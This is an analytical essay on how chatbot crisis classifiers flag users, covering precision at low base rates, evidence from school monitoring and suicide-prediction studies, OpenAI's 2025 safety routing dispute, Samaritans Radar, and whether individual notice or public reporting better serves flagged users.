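A second flag would make it almost certain that a user is in crisis if the classifier's errors were independent. With 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, one flag gives odds of 1.35 to 1 that the user is a real case, and a second independent flag would multiply those odds by 900. But a classifier that flags one of a novelist's chapters would probably flag the next whether or not she was in crisis, so the second flag adds almost no evidence.

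Precision can hide the same difference. For example, 1 million of the 800 million users might spend the week writing fiction about suicide. If the classifier flags half of the writers who are not in crisis, makes no other false positives, and finds 90% of real cases in both groups, its overall precision is about 68%. That figure doesn't describe either group, because every flag on other users is correct and almost every flag on a writer is wrong. If writers are in crisis as often as other users, only about 1,350 of the roughly 500,000 flagged writers are real cases, or 0.3%. Even if writers were ten times as likely to be in crisis, fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct.

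Precision also depends on whether an accuracy figure is for single messages, conversations or users. Suppose a classifier scores each message separately with 99.99% specificity, and a user without the sign sends 70 messages a week (an invented number). If the errors were independent, that user would have about a 0.7% chance of at least one false flag that week, so specificity per user would be only about 99.3%. With 90% recall, precision would be about 16%, rather than the 93% a reader might expect from the table above.

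### What researchers have measured

In the audit of Ash, the mental health chatbot, the AI judge had a precision of 54.5% at a prevalence of 1%. With the same recall and specificity, its precision would be about 15% at a prevalence of 0.15%. The 95% confidence interval for its specificity is 98.1% to 99.7%, which gives a precision between 7% and 33% at this lower prevalence.

This may be too pessimistic for ChatGPT. Ash's users come to talk about their mental health, so even their ordinary conversations contain material that could confuse a classifier. Most ChatGPT users want help with other things, such as spreadsheets, and those requests are unlikely to trigger a false flag. On the other hand, people also use ChatGPT to write fiction, which could trigger false flags and is probably rare in Ash conversations. Stamatis and colleagues also studied only users who had agreed to share their data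 for research, and note that these people may differ from other users.

The audit also shows how much the results depend on the threshold for flagging. The researchers ran the judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025, they sent a conversation to clinicians if at least one run flagged it and Ash's live classifier had not. Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 45 of the 276 conversations they reviewed, or 16%. That rule produced too many false positives to keep up with, so in December the researchers required at least three runs to agree. Clinicians then confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. They saw only conversations that the live classifier had not flagged, so these percentages don't measure the judge's overall precision. They still illustrate how a company could use the same model and triple the share of flags that its reviewers confirm by changing one rule.

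Recall is also difficult with real users. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors showed how strong the thoughts were. When the user later wrote only in the code, the live classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognized the code and offered crisis resources.

Different models can also produce very different counts from the same text. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three commercial models judge 3,000 chatbot messages from 20 scripted scenarios, many of which build toward a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a crisis in 16.2% of the messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12.0% and GPT-5.4 mini in 10.7%. The models mostly agreed about which messages to flag, with a score of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but Claude's count was still about 50% higher than GPT's. A company that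 switched from one model to another could report a large rise in crises without any change among its users.

Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. Keeman and Keeman compared the models with a psychologist on 173 of the messages, and the psychologist flagged 12 of them.

| Model | Messages flagged | Psychologist agreed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14 | 9 | 64% | 75% |
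| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 9 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 83% |

All three flagged more than the psychologist did. Keeman and Keeman consider this safe for a screening tool, because a false alarm only means that a reviewer takes a second look. That is true if the flag goes to a reviewer and stops there. The comparison is small, and it uses the judgment of one psychologist, who helped design the test, as the correct answer. Precision figures from a test set also don't apply to ordinary traffic.

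Experts disagree about what counts as a crisis. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, asked four people with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience to sort 206 user messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". Pairs of experts chose the same label about 66% of the time, for an average kappa of 0.55. The best of the three models tested, GPT-4o mini, had an average kappa of 0.65 with the experts. This doesn't make the model a better judge than the experts, since it may choose the most typical label while each expert has idiosyncrasies.

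The experts disagreed mostly about less clear-cut categories. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. They rarely confused suicidal thoughts with anything else, which is encouraging for OpenAI's 0.15% figure. But their category included passive thoughts such as wishing not to exist, while OpenAI's figure counts only users who show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The same flag can therefore be correct under one definition and wrong under the other.

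Running a model again doesn't resolve this. GPT-4o mini's answers were almost perfectly consistent across three runs, with a kappa of 0.94, even though they often differed from the experts'. If it misclassifies the novelist's chapter once, it will probably do so again.

### False alarms in schools

Schools have used similar software for years, and some have recorded what happened to the alerts. Gaggle, one of the main products, scans what students write and store on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others, and for things like nudity. For the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them nonissues, including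 over 200 false alarms from homework.

The people who received the alerts considered only a little over a third of them worth pursuing. The alerts covered several kinds of problem and the data don't separate them, so this fraction can't be used as a precision figure for suicide risk. It also doesn't show how many students in trouble Gaggle missed. Officials defended the software, saying that it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That can be true even if most alerts weren't worth pursuing. If 50 (an invented number) of the 1,200 alerts were about imminent threats, the district might well consider the system worthwhile even though the other 96% were about something less serious or nothing at all.

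Some of the errors involved students' writing. One Lawrence student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that Gaggle alerts involved about 10% of students in the Vancouver, Washington, district between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. The principal's office called in one student there after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene.

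The higher rate at the arts school is what we would expect if people who write about dark subjects are repeatedly flagged by mistake, and a district-wide average of 10% would hide that pattern. The rate doesn't prove that creative writing caused the difference, because the school's students might be in distress more often or more willing to write about it.

Lurye reports that technology companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the public can learn them only where schools track the results. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation. The hospitalizations are not evidence that those 72 alerts were right, because the purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether the person is a danger.

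### Detecting a crisis and predicting a death

Predicting who will come to harm is much harder than detecting a crisis, and the accuracy is lower. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review in *JAMA Psychiatry*, covered 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good overall accuracy (at least 0.80), but when they predicted that someone would die by suicide, most were right 1% of the time or less.

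Machine learning has done little to change this. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predicted suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Pooled specificity was 91% to 95%, and pooled recall was 45% to 82%. Precision was only 6% to 17%, even though many of the studies concerned psychiatric or hospital patients, who are at higher risk than the public. One of the studies followed 111,843 people from the general population of South Korea. Its algorithm flagged about two thirds of those who died by suicide, but only 0.3% of all the people it flagged died by suicide.

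Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a single algorithm would perform in different groups. They assumed that a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by ten, which is slightly better performance than that of the algorithms they reviewed.

| Group and outcome | Rate over one year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People discharged from hospital after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
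| People discharged from hospital after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The algorithm is equally good in all three rows, and only the base rate changes. A chatbot's users are closer to the first group than to the other two.

These results are a strong reason not to treat a flag as a prediction of what the user will do. They don't show that crisis classifiers are bad at detection, because the models in the two reviews mostly used health records. A man's statement to a chatbot tonight that he has a plan is probably stronger evidence of danger than a diagnosis from last year.

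Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are not accurate enough to decide who gets treatment. For people who come to hospital after self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. A chatbot company can't assess 800 million people that way, so it has to use some kind of screening. But it can treat a flag as a reason to ask the user what is going on, which would help to distinguish the man from the novelist.

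## What counts as telling a user

Suppose ChatGPT flags a novelist's chapter and passes her next message to another model. OpenAI may have announced this practice months earlier, and ChatGPT may name the model if she asks. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had disclosed the practice, even if nobody told her about the switch.

### Five kinds of disclosure

In a *general statement*, a company tells the public that it scans conversations and may act on what it finds. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. Users could not learn from this announcement whether their own conversations had been rerouted.

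An *unexplained action* is a change that the user can see but isn't given a reason for, such as a helpline banner, a refusal or a reply from a different model.

A *statement of the flag* tells a particular user that the system flagged her conversation. A *statement about other people* tells her that a reviewer, a parent or someone else will read the conversation or hear about it. An *answer on request* is information she gets only if she asks.

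| Kind | What she learns about the flag | Reason | Consequences | How to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | That the company flags some users | The signs it looks for | What might happen to someone | At most, a general contact or setting |
| Unexplained action | Nothing, unless she guesses | None | The change she can see | Nothing |
| Statement of the flag | That it exists | Only if the company adds it | Only if the company adds them | Only if the company adds it |
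| Statement about other people | That it probably exists | Often a rough idea | Who else will know | Possibly, if it comes early enough |
| Answer on request | Depends on her question | Depends on her question | Depends on her question | She can ask again |

A company gives a user individual notice when it tells her that it flagged her conversation. A statement about other people also counts if it makes clear that something in her conversation led to it. If she gets only a general statement or an unexplained action, the company has flagged her silently. Agreeing in advance doesn't change this. An adult who sets up OpenAI's Trusted Contact knows that the company might alert a friend, but she can't learn from the setup that it has done so.

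### The September 2025 routing case

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detects "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It would do this regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick into breaking them.

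Users noticed the switching at the end of the month. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. The technical data behind the replies showed that some came from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The model the user had chosen answered a request to distil ChatGPT's last reply, but the safety model answered when the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using a pet name for the chatbot.

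Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection as well as distress. Two messages from different points in a conversation can't establish that, because the routing may also have depended on earlier messages. But The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results, and OpenAI soon confirmed that the routing existed.

On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". He wrote that it worked message by message and that any switch away from the default model was temporary. He added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." He said the trigger was "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. Readers of the earlier announcement would have expected a switch during a crisis but not after a compliment. heise online's *ChatGPT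 changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

Some of the anger was about who chooses the model. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults deserve to choose their own model. Being told about each switch would not have satisfied this user, who wanted to be able to refuse the switch.

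Others objected to the secrecy, or to what the switch implied about them. Lex argued that because OpenAI had justified the routing as a response to acute distress, it was implicitly labelling everyone it rerouted as a potential crisis case. Notifying each user would have ended the secrecy and revealed the label. Some users would have resented the label, but they could have disputed it.

In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber described being stuck with a more limited model whatever they selected. They learned about the safety routing only by asking customer support, and still suspected a bug. They may have been right, since Turley had described the switch as temporary, but without notice they couldn't tell whether they had been flagged or the system had malfunctioned.

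In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another user reported that a label identified GPT-5 as the model that had answered, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The user asked whether tone, length or a safety filter had caused the switch. If the account is accurate, the label was an unexplained action, because it identified the model but gave no reason for the change.

### Whether an answer on request is notice

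Turley's assurance helped people who already suspected a switch. The novelist would have had no reason to ask. If a reply seemed flat or cautious, she might have blamed her own prompt.

News coverage gave some users a reason to ask which model was active, but even they could ask too late. The routing worked message by message, and a plain question about the model might not trigger it. By the time the novelist asked, her usual model could have been back, and ChatGPT could have correctly named it without revealing the earlier switch. In August 2025, The Decoder described a feature that let users hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written a particular answer. This avoids the timing problem, but she would have to check every reply to rely on it.

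Users also can't tell from a model's name why it answered. On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI would route conversations with such signs to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto, which picks a model automatically, or a model without reasoning. But GPT-5 Instant also answered ordinary questions, so a user of GPT-5 Auto who learned that GPT-5 Instant had written a reply could not tell whether the system had detected distress or had received an easy question.

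Answering users only when they ask does not count as notice if they have no reason to ask, but it can add to notice. If a reply from a different model carried a label such as "Why did the model change?", the label would give the user a reason to ask, and the answer could supply the details.

### Whether OpenAI labels routing now

OpenAI does not appear to have introduced such a label. In October 2025, it promised that ChatGPT would continue to name the active model when asked. Neither its model release notes up to August 2026 nor its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for May to September 2026 mention a label for safety routing.

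OpenAI has changed the routing since the dispute. About four months after GPT-5's launch, it removed the automatic router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. This also ended the routing of distressed conversations for those users. OpenAI justified the change by saying that their default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now scored better on safety tests. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaints were about, from ChatGPT.

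Model names have also become less prominent. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* reported in 2026 that subscribers now chose between "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro", and might not learn which model had answered. It added that usage limits could cause a switch between models, so a user who noticed a switch would have several possible explanations for it.

If one model now handles both spreadsheets and crises, a company may have no model switch to disclose. It can still flag a conversation and have the same model reply more cautiously. A label that only discloses routing wouldn't tell the user about this, so the company needs to disclose the flag.

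OpenAI has built more specific disclosures for other purposes. In May 2026, it introduced a "Sources" icon that shows which memories and past chats helped personalize a reply and lets the user correct or delete them, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. In June, it let subscribers turn off automatic switching to a slower model for harder questions. In September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, has extra monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause the conversation so the user can review it and decide what to do.

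The pause comes closest to individual notice, because the user learns of a possible problem in their own conversation and can respond. It concerns a software mistake, which is easier to raise than a suspicion that the user is suicidal. But OpenAI can evidently attach an explanation to a single reply and wait for an answer.

### Samaritans Radar

In the routing case, OpenAI at least told affected users who asked which model had answered. Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter app that the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched on 29 October 2014, sent its alerts to other people instead of the person flagged. Anyone who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed posted a phrase that might indicate distress, such as "I hate myself". The email linked to the post and to guidance on how to offer support.

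Radar did not notify the person whose post it flagged. At launch, Samaritans (2014) stressed that Radar sent its alerts only to the subscriber's email address. Its website openly stated that the people a subscriber followed would not be notified, according to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*. This was a general statement about how Radar worked, but someone who had never heard of the app would not know to look for it. The alert about her specific post went to a subscriber, and she would learn of it only if the subscriber told her.

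Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after launch, and closed it permanently on 10 March 2015. In its account of the closure, Samaritans acknowledges privacy concerns, because the app monitored people without notifying them or asking for their consent. Critics had also warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find out when someone was vulnerable, and that people would censor their posts. The general statement may have made that fear worse, since anyone who had heard about Radar knew that followers might be getting alerts about them but could not find out whether any were.

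Samaritans defended the app by saying that subscribers could see the posts anyway. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rejected this in a December 2014 letter to the charity, published in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The ICO reasoned that readers would give a lot of weight to an email from Samaritans, and so would view the flagged post differently from the original. It also cited media figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. If that is right, 24 of every 25 emails gave a subscriber a wrong impression of someone who had no chance to correct it.

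The author had published her words, but not a suicide prevention charity's suggestion that she might be struggling to cope. Similarly, a chatbot user knows what she typed but not what a classifier inferred from it.

Organizations that often used the trigger phrases could ask Samaritans to leave them out of the scans. After the criticism, the charity extended this option to individuals, who had to send it a direct message. The option had the same weakness as ChatGPT's answer on request, because only people who already knew about the app could ask.

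The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law. It also understood that no complaint had shown that anyone suffered actual damage or distress while the app was running. This is only weak evidence that Radar did little harm in nine days, because most of the people whose tweets it flagged would not have known there was an alert to complain about.

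Twitter handled reports of suicidal users differently. According to the charity's launch announcement, Twitter's staff checked each report and, if they thought it was accurate, contacted both the person who made it and the person at risk with recommendations and the details for Samaritans. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the message to the person at risk mentioned the report.

### A helpline for everyone and a caring question

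When a chatbot shows a helpline number to everyone who mentions suicide, the software has classified the message by subject without assessing the user. A novelist who sees the number after sharing a chapter would agree that the chapter mentions suicide, and if nothing else happens, there is little more to tell her.

A helpline number shown to everyone who mentions suicide does not tell a user whether a second system has flagged her conversation for human review, which is the classification that matters to her. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people mention suicide in a week and all of them see the number, while a classifier sends 50 of their conversations to human reviewers. If a novelist among them knows nothing else about how the classifier chooses, the chance that her conversation is one of the 50 is 5% both before and after she sees the number, because all 1,000 people see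 it.

A helpline that appears only after a flag lets users infer that they were flagged, but only if they know what triggers it. Someone who has read Anthropic's help page can work out that a detection system triggered Claude's banner, while other users may assume that everyone gets the same message. Even users who have read the page can't tell whether the system classified them as at risk or as writing fiction, because Anthropic's classifier flags both.

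In the other case, a classifier prompts the chatbot to ask, "Is this about you, or is it for something you're writing? Are you safe right now?" The novelist learns much more from this than from being shown a helpline, because she knows what the concern is and can answer it. She doesn't know that a separate classifier was involved, but this hardly matters if the system uses the flag only to prompt the questions and discards it once she has explained. In that case, she has nearly everything that notice could give her.

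When an automated check flags a user and the chatbot responds by asking about suicidal thoughts, the question alone doesn't tell the user about the flag. This omission matters more if the flag or the answer is used later. A man might tell a concerned listener that he has thought about dying, but give a guarded answer if he knew that it could lead to an alert to someone he knows. The question also doesn't reveal whether the company will keep a record. If the system writes one of OpenAI's safety summaries about him, he won't learn of it from the question. The chatbot could provide most of the missing information by adding that an automated check prompted the question and explaining what will happen to the answer.

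### What adequate notice requires

Adequate notice has to reach the person whose conversation the system flagged. An email to a follower or a blog post that the flagged user may never read is not enough.

Notice also has to arrive while the user can still act on it. If the company routes a conversation to a different model, the notice has to come with that model's first reply. If it alerts a parent or friend, the notice has to come before the alert, or at the same time if the company thinks waiting would be dangerous. A novelist who learns a month later that a reviewer read her chapter can complain, but it is too late to tell the reviewer beforehand that the chapter was fiction.

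The message should make clear what the system inferred and how strong the claim is. For example, "This conversation mentions suicide" is a claim about the user's words, while "you may be at risk" is a claim about the user. Users don't need the score or the threshold to understand either claim, and they couldn't tell from a model's name which one the system had made.

She also needs to know what follows from the flag, including who can read the conversation, whether the chatbot will behave differently, and how long any record lasts. If nobody has read her words, it is worth telling her, because she might otherwise imagine something worse.

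Finally, she must be able to answer, and her answer must be able to change something. A button that dismisses a banner clears the screen but may leave the flag in place. For the novelist, a message that meets all of these conditions could be short:

> An automated check flagged this chat as possibly showing a risk of suicide. A different model will reply for now. Nobody has read the chat, and we will delete the flag after 30 days. If this is fiction, you can tell us here and we will remove the flag immediately.

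The wording is easy to write, but the last sentence would be false unless the company had also built a way to review her answer and remove the mark.

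## The argument that public reporting is enough

A company that notifies every flagged user also needs a way to handle their replies. It could instead put that effort into improving its classifier and publish how well the classifier works. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. The important errors lie in thresholds and policies, so people find and correct them by looking at the whole system, not at one case at a time.
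2. Outside experts can use statistics, while most individuals can do little with a notice.
3. If a flag only adds a helpline number or a more careful reply, the user loses little by not knowing about it.
4. Notices to millions of people, many of them wrongly flagged, have costs of their own.

Therefore, good public reporting can replace individual notice.

The first two premises draw on serious legal scholarship, but the scholars were writing about social media and consumer disclosures, and their proposals differ from the argument's conclusion.

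### Premise 1: the important errors lie in the system

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, made this argument about social media in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Content moderation means deciding what people may post and how widely it spreads. Douek argues that regulators and scholars picture it as a kind of court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another and users appeal when they lose. She thinks this picture is misleading because of the scale and speed of online speech. In her view, companies make the key decisions earlier, when they design their systems, and giving users ever more rights of review produces "accountability theatre".

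In Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), an interview about the article, Douek gives an example from the start of the pandemic. Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its enforcement also removed posts by volunteer mask makers. Weaker enforcement would have let through more advertisements, possibly for counterfeit masks. An appeal could have restored one volunteer's post but not settled which of the two errors Facebook should prefer.

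Setting the threshold of a crisis classifier involves the same kind of choice. At 99.9% specificity, the classifier would wrongly flag roughly 799,000 people each week. If one in a hundred of them objected and OpenAI corrected every one of those flags, it would help about 8,000 people. Halving the false positive rate would spare about 400,000 people, most of whom would never have objected.

Complaints also give a skewed picture of the errors. Douek cites a figure from the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta set up to hear appeals about content. People appealed against the removal of their own posts 20 times as often as they asked for the removal of someone else's. She sees no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removed posts 20 times as often as it wrongly left them up.

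The imbalance would be even worse for crisis flags. A novelist who learns about a false flag can complain, but a man in crisis whom the classifier missed gets no notice to complain about. If the company adjusted its threshold in response to complaints, it would keep raising the threshold and miss more people like him. This is probably the best reason to accept the premise.

Douek told Hendrix that regulation built around individual rights would be a waste of time. But she also said that, after reading many reports on the number of posts companies had removed, she was "none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforced its rules.

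Her own proposals are more demanding. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Cory Doctorow's summary of her draft, lists several. Companies would publish annual plans for enforcing their rules and disclose how their errors are distributed. They would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who handle growth and lobbying. An external regulator could receive complaints, and reviewers could examine every adverse decision of one type over a given period.

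OpenAI's 0.15% estimate falls far short of this. Some of the proposals would work without individual notice, since a company's own records are enough to review every decision of one type. A complaints body would need individual notice, because people can't complain about being flagged if they don't know it happened.

Kate Klonick, a law professor whose earlier work Douek had criticized, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but she objects that Douek presents a false choice. She argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so understanding the system requires understanding them, and that systemic reforms should add to individual procedures instead of replacing them. Klonick also doubts that more reporting will end theater. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research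 on factories, which found that closer observation can lead people to hide what they do.

Klonick's objection applies especially to crisis flags, because the flagged person often knows something that nobody else does. A reviewer can tell that a novelist's chapter is about suicide, but the novelist knows whether she is in danger. If the company never asks her, its error rates depend on what reviewers infer from the text.

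A defender of public reporting can reply that the company could measure the classifier's precision by asking a random sample of flagged users, without notifying everyone. With 1,000 answers, the margin of sampling error would be about three percentage points. The true uncertainty would be larger, since some people would ignore the question and others would deny being in danger when they were. The estimate would still be better than one based on appeals, because it would avoid the skew that comes from relying on complaints.

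The premise holds up well as a claim about how to improve a classifier, but it leaves open whether the people outside the sample have their own reasons to know.

### Premise 2: experts can use statistics, and individuals can't use notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, have argued for years that the disclosures companies must give consumers do not work. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) argues that they fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm the people they are supposed to help. It emphasizes people's limited ability to use the information. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) is harsher, stating that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". It describes disclosures as fine print that everybody derides and endless terms that everybody clicks.

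People could also stop reading notices about crisis flags. A novelist writing about suicide might get one every week, and by the fifth she would probably dismiss it unread. Someone in severe distress may be unable to think about what a classifier inferred and what the company will do next.

Experts can use public statistics to help flagged users who never read them. If a researcher discovers that a classifier wrongly flags fiction ten times as often as other writing, and the company fixes the problem, every novelist who uses the chatbot benefits. Pluralistic reports that Douek uses the US Federal Trade Commission's work on privacy as a precedent. The commission made companies publish their privacy policies and held them to those policies, which created evidence and political will for privacy regulation. Even if customers click past a policy without reading it, a regulator can compare it with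 what the company does.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument doesn't support public reporting, though. Published statistics are disclosures too, and experts may use them well or badly. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that policymakers sometimes have to "bite the bullet" and work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response. By that reasoning, if wrong flags do serious damage, a regulator should consider limiting what companies may do with a flag, not just which disclosures to require.

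The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. A notice about a flag might be one of them, because it can be short, concerns one event, and can arrive while the event still matters. It is more like a bank's text message asking whether you made a payment than a privacy policy. The novelist can explain that she is writing a novel without understanding classifiers, just as a bank customer can answer the text without understanding fraud detection.

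The comparison with a bank has limits. A cardholder usually knows whether he made a payment and has no reason to hide it, but a man thinking about suicide may not want to admit it, and a person with mania may believe that nothing is wrong. The premise therefore seems right about some of the people the company most wants to help. It is much weaker for people like the novelist, who could correct a false flag in one sentence.

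The claim about experts also depends on what they get to see, and OpenAI has not published its classifier's error rates.

### Premise 3: the user loses little by not knowing

The harm of an action is different from the harm of not disclosing it. Suppose the company will do the same thing whether or not it tells the user. If we set aside any right to know, not telling her harms her only if she would have acted differently with the information.

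She usually wouldn't if she is only shown a helpline number, because she can already see it and can ignore it or use it. In an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), Douek argues that procedural protections should depend on the consequences for the user. A platform may be able to offer less protection when it attaches an information link to every post mentioning 5G than when it removes an entire account, which she thinks calls for "robust procedural protections". A helpline number under every conversation that mentions suicide is much like the 5G link, so her argument supports treating it lightly.

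A more careful reply can be almost as harmless, depending on what the user wanted it for. Suppose the novelist asks whether her narrator's despair is convincing, and the chatbot, because of a flag, suggests a more hopeful scene. She may take this as literary criticism and rewrite the chapter. If she knew that a flag had prompted the suggestion, she would probably ignore it. Her loss is small, but it happens because nobody told her about the flag, and she cannot notice it.

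Routing a conversation to another model may help a man in crisis if that model follows safety guidelines more consistently, as OpenAI claims. But the novelist pays for a subscription partly to choose her model. If she doesn't know about the switch, she can't rephrase her request or give the reply less weight, and she may blame the wrong model for a bad answer.

A defender could reply that the user subscribed to a service that changes all the time, and that one rerouted message is trivial. If she pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages (both invented numbers), each message costs her about seven cents. This argument is fair for someone whose messages are rarely rerouted. It doesn't work for a novelist whose book triggers rerouting every day, because she is then paying mostly for the substitute model, or for anyone who makes an important decision based on a rerouted message's answer.

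The premise fails for human reading of private messages, because staff can review a user's conversations without changing anything she sees, so she can't tell that anyone has read them. If she knew, she might explain that a chapter she wrote was fiction, stop mentioning her sister's illness, or take her writing elsewhere.

A general warning that staff may read some conversations gives users a chance to be careful, but it also gives people whose conversations nobody will ever read a reason to hold back. Publishing the rate would help with that, because most users can relax if reviewers read only one conversation in 10,000, but it wouldn't help the person whose conversation they read.

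The premise covers only helplines and careful replies. A company could still argue that a human review that leads to nothing does no harm, because the reviewer closes the case and only a notice would upset the user. That may be true in many cases, but it is a different argument. To use the premise to justify silence about human review, an alert to a parent or the closing of an account, a company has to show separately that the user loses little. Douek's example of account removal suggests that she would not give a company much latitude there. In her 2022 interview she is more skeptical of individual procedures, but her examples are mostly about single posts.

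### Premise 4: millions of notices have their own costs

With 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, a company that notified everyone it flagged would send about 1.88 million notices a week, and more than four in ten would go to people without the sign. The suggestion might upset some of those people, and the company would have to deal with their replies.

Suppose 5% of the people notified dispute the flag and a reviewer spends five minutes on each dispute. (Both numbers are invented.) The company would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Large companies could afford this, but smaller ones might not. The reviewers would also have to read the disputed conversations, so a policy meant to protect privacy could lead strangers to read many more private messages.

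Legal scholars have raised similar concerns about the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Douek objected to a draft requirement that companies keep an appeal system open for six months after a decision, and said there was no evidence that such procedures would make decisions more accurate. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, compares such proposals to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the territory it depicts. She thinks they reflect a hope that enough rules and procedures can make messy human behavior predictable.

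One objection is that every wrong notice corresponds to a wrong flag, so withholding notices reduces complaints without reducing errors. If a company has too many false positives to tell users about them, it may also have too many to justify acting on its flags.

The objection is a good one, but a notice can do more harm than the action it describes. A helpline number shown to the wrong person might take a second of her time, while a message saying that she may be suicidal could bother her for days. In that case, the company would be right to show the number and leave out the message.

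The reply works only for actions milder than the notice, and more serious actions are presumably much rarer. If the company passes one flag in a hundred to a human reviewer and notifies only those users, it sends about 19,000 notices a week. On the same assumptions, two reviewers could handle the disputes. Cost is therefore a strong argument against telling users about every flag, but a weak one against telling them when a person has read their conversation.

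### How far better reporting could go

Even for the mild actions, the conclusion is only about *good* public reporting. A company could improve its reporting in four steps.

The first statistic is the prevalence of crisis conversations, which OpenAI published in October 2025. A user who suspects she was flagged can learn from it that conversations like hers are not unusual.

The second step is to publish error rates at each threshold the company uses or has considered. Here is an example with invented error rates, for 800 million users of whom 1.2 million are real cases.

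| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Real cases missed | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 480,000 | 80,000 |
| Middle | 85% | 0.1% | 180,000 | 799,000 |
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 60,000 | 3,994,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 300,000 more people in crisis and wrongly flags about 719,000 more, or 2.4 false flags for each extra person found. Lowering it again, from middle to low, adds about 27 false flags for each extra person found. Reasonable people could support the first change and oppose the second, or support both if flagged users are only shown a helpline number. They could not see this choice from individual notices, however many they collected.

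The rates would be most useful to the novelist if the company broke them down by type of use, as Douek's call for the distribution of errors suggests. The novelist could then see how often the classifier is wrong about fiction.

The third step is to report the outcomes of each action. Douek cites Twitter, which asked users whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it and reported that 40% more people then opened the article. A chatbot company could similarly report how many people used a helpline after seeing its number, how often reviewers dismissed a flag, and how many parents found an alert mistaken. To show that an action made a difference, the company would need a comparison, such as two versions of the same banner. Users could then learn what usually follows a flag and whether that tends to help.

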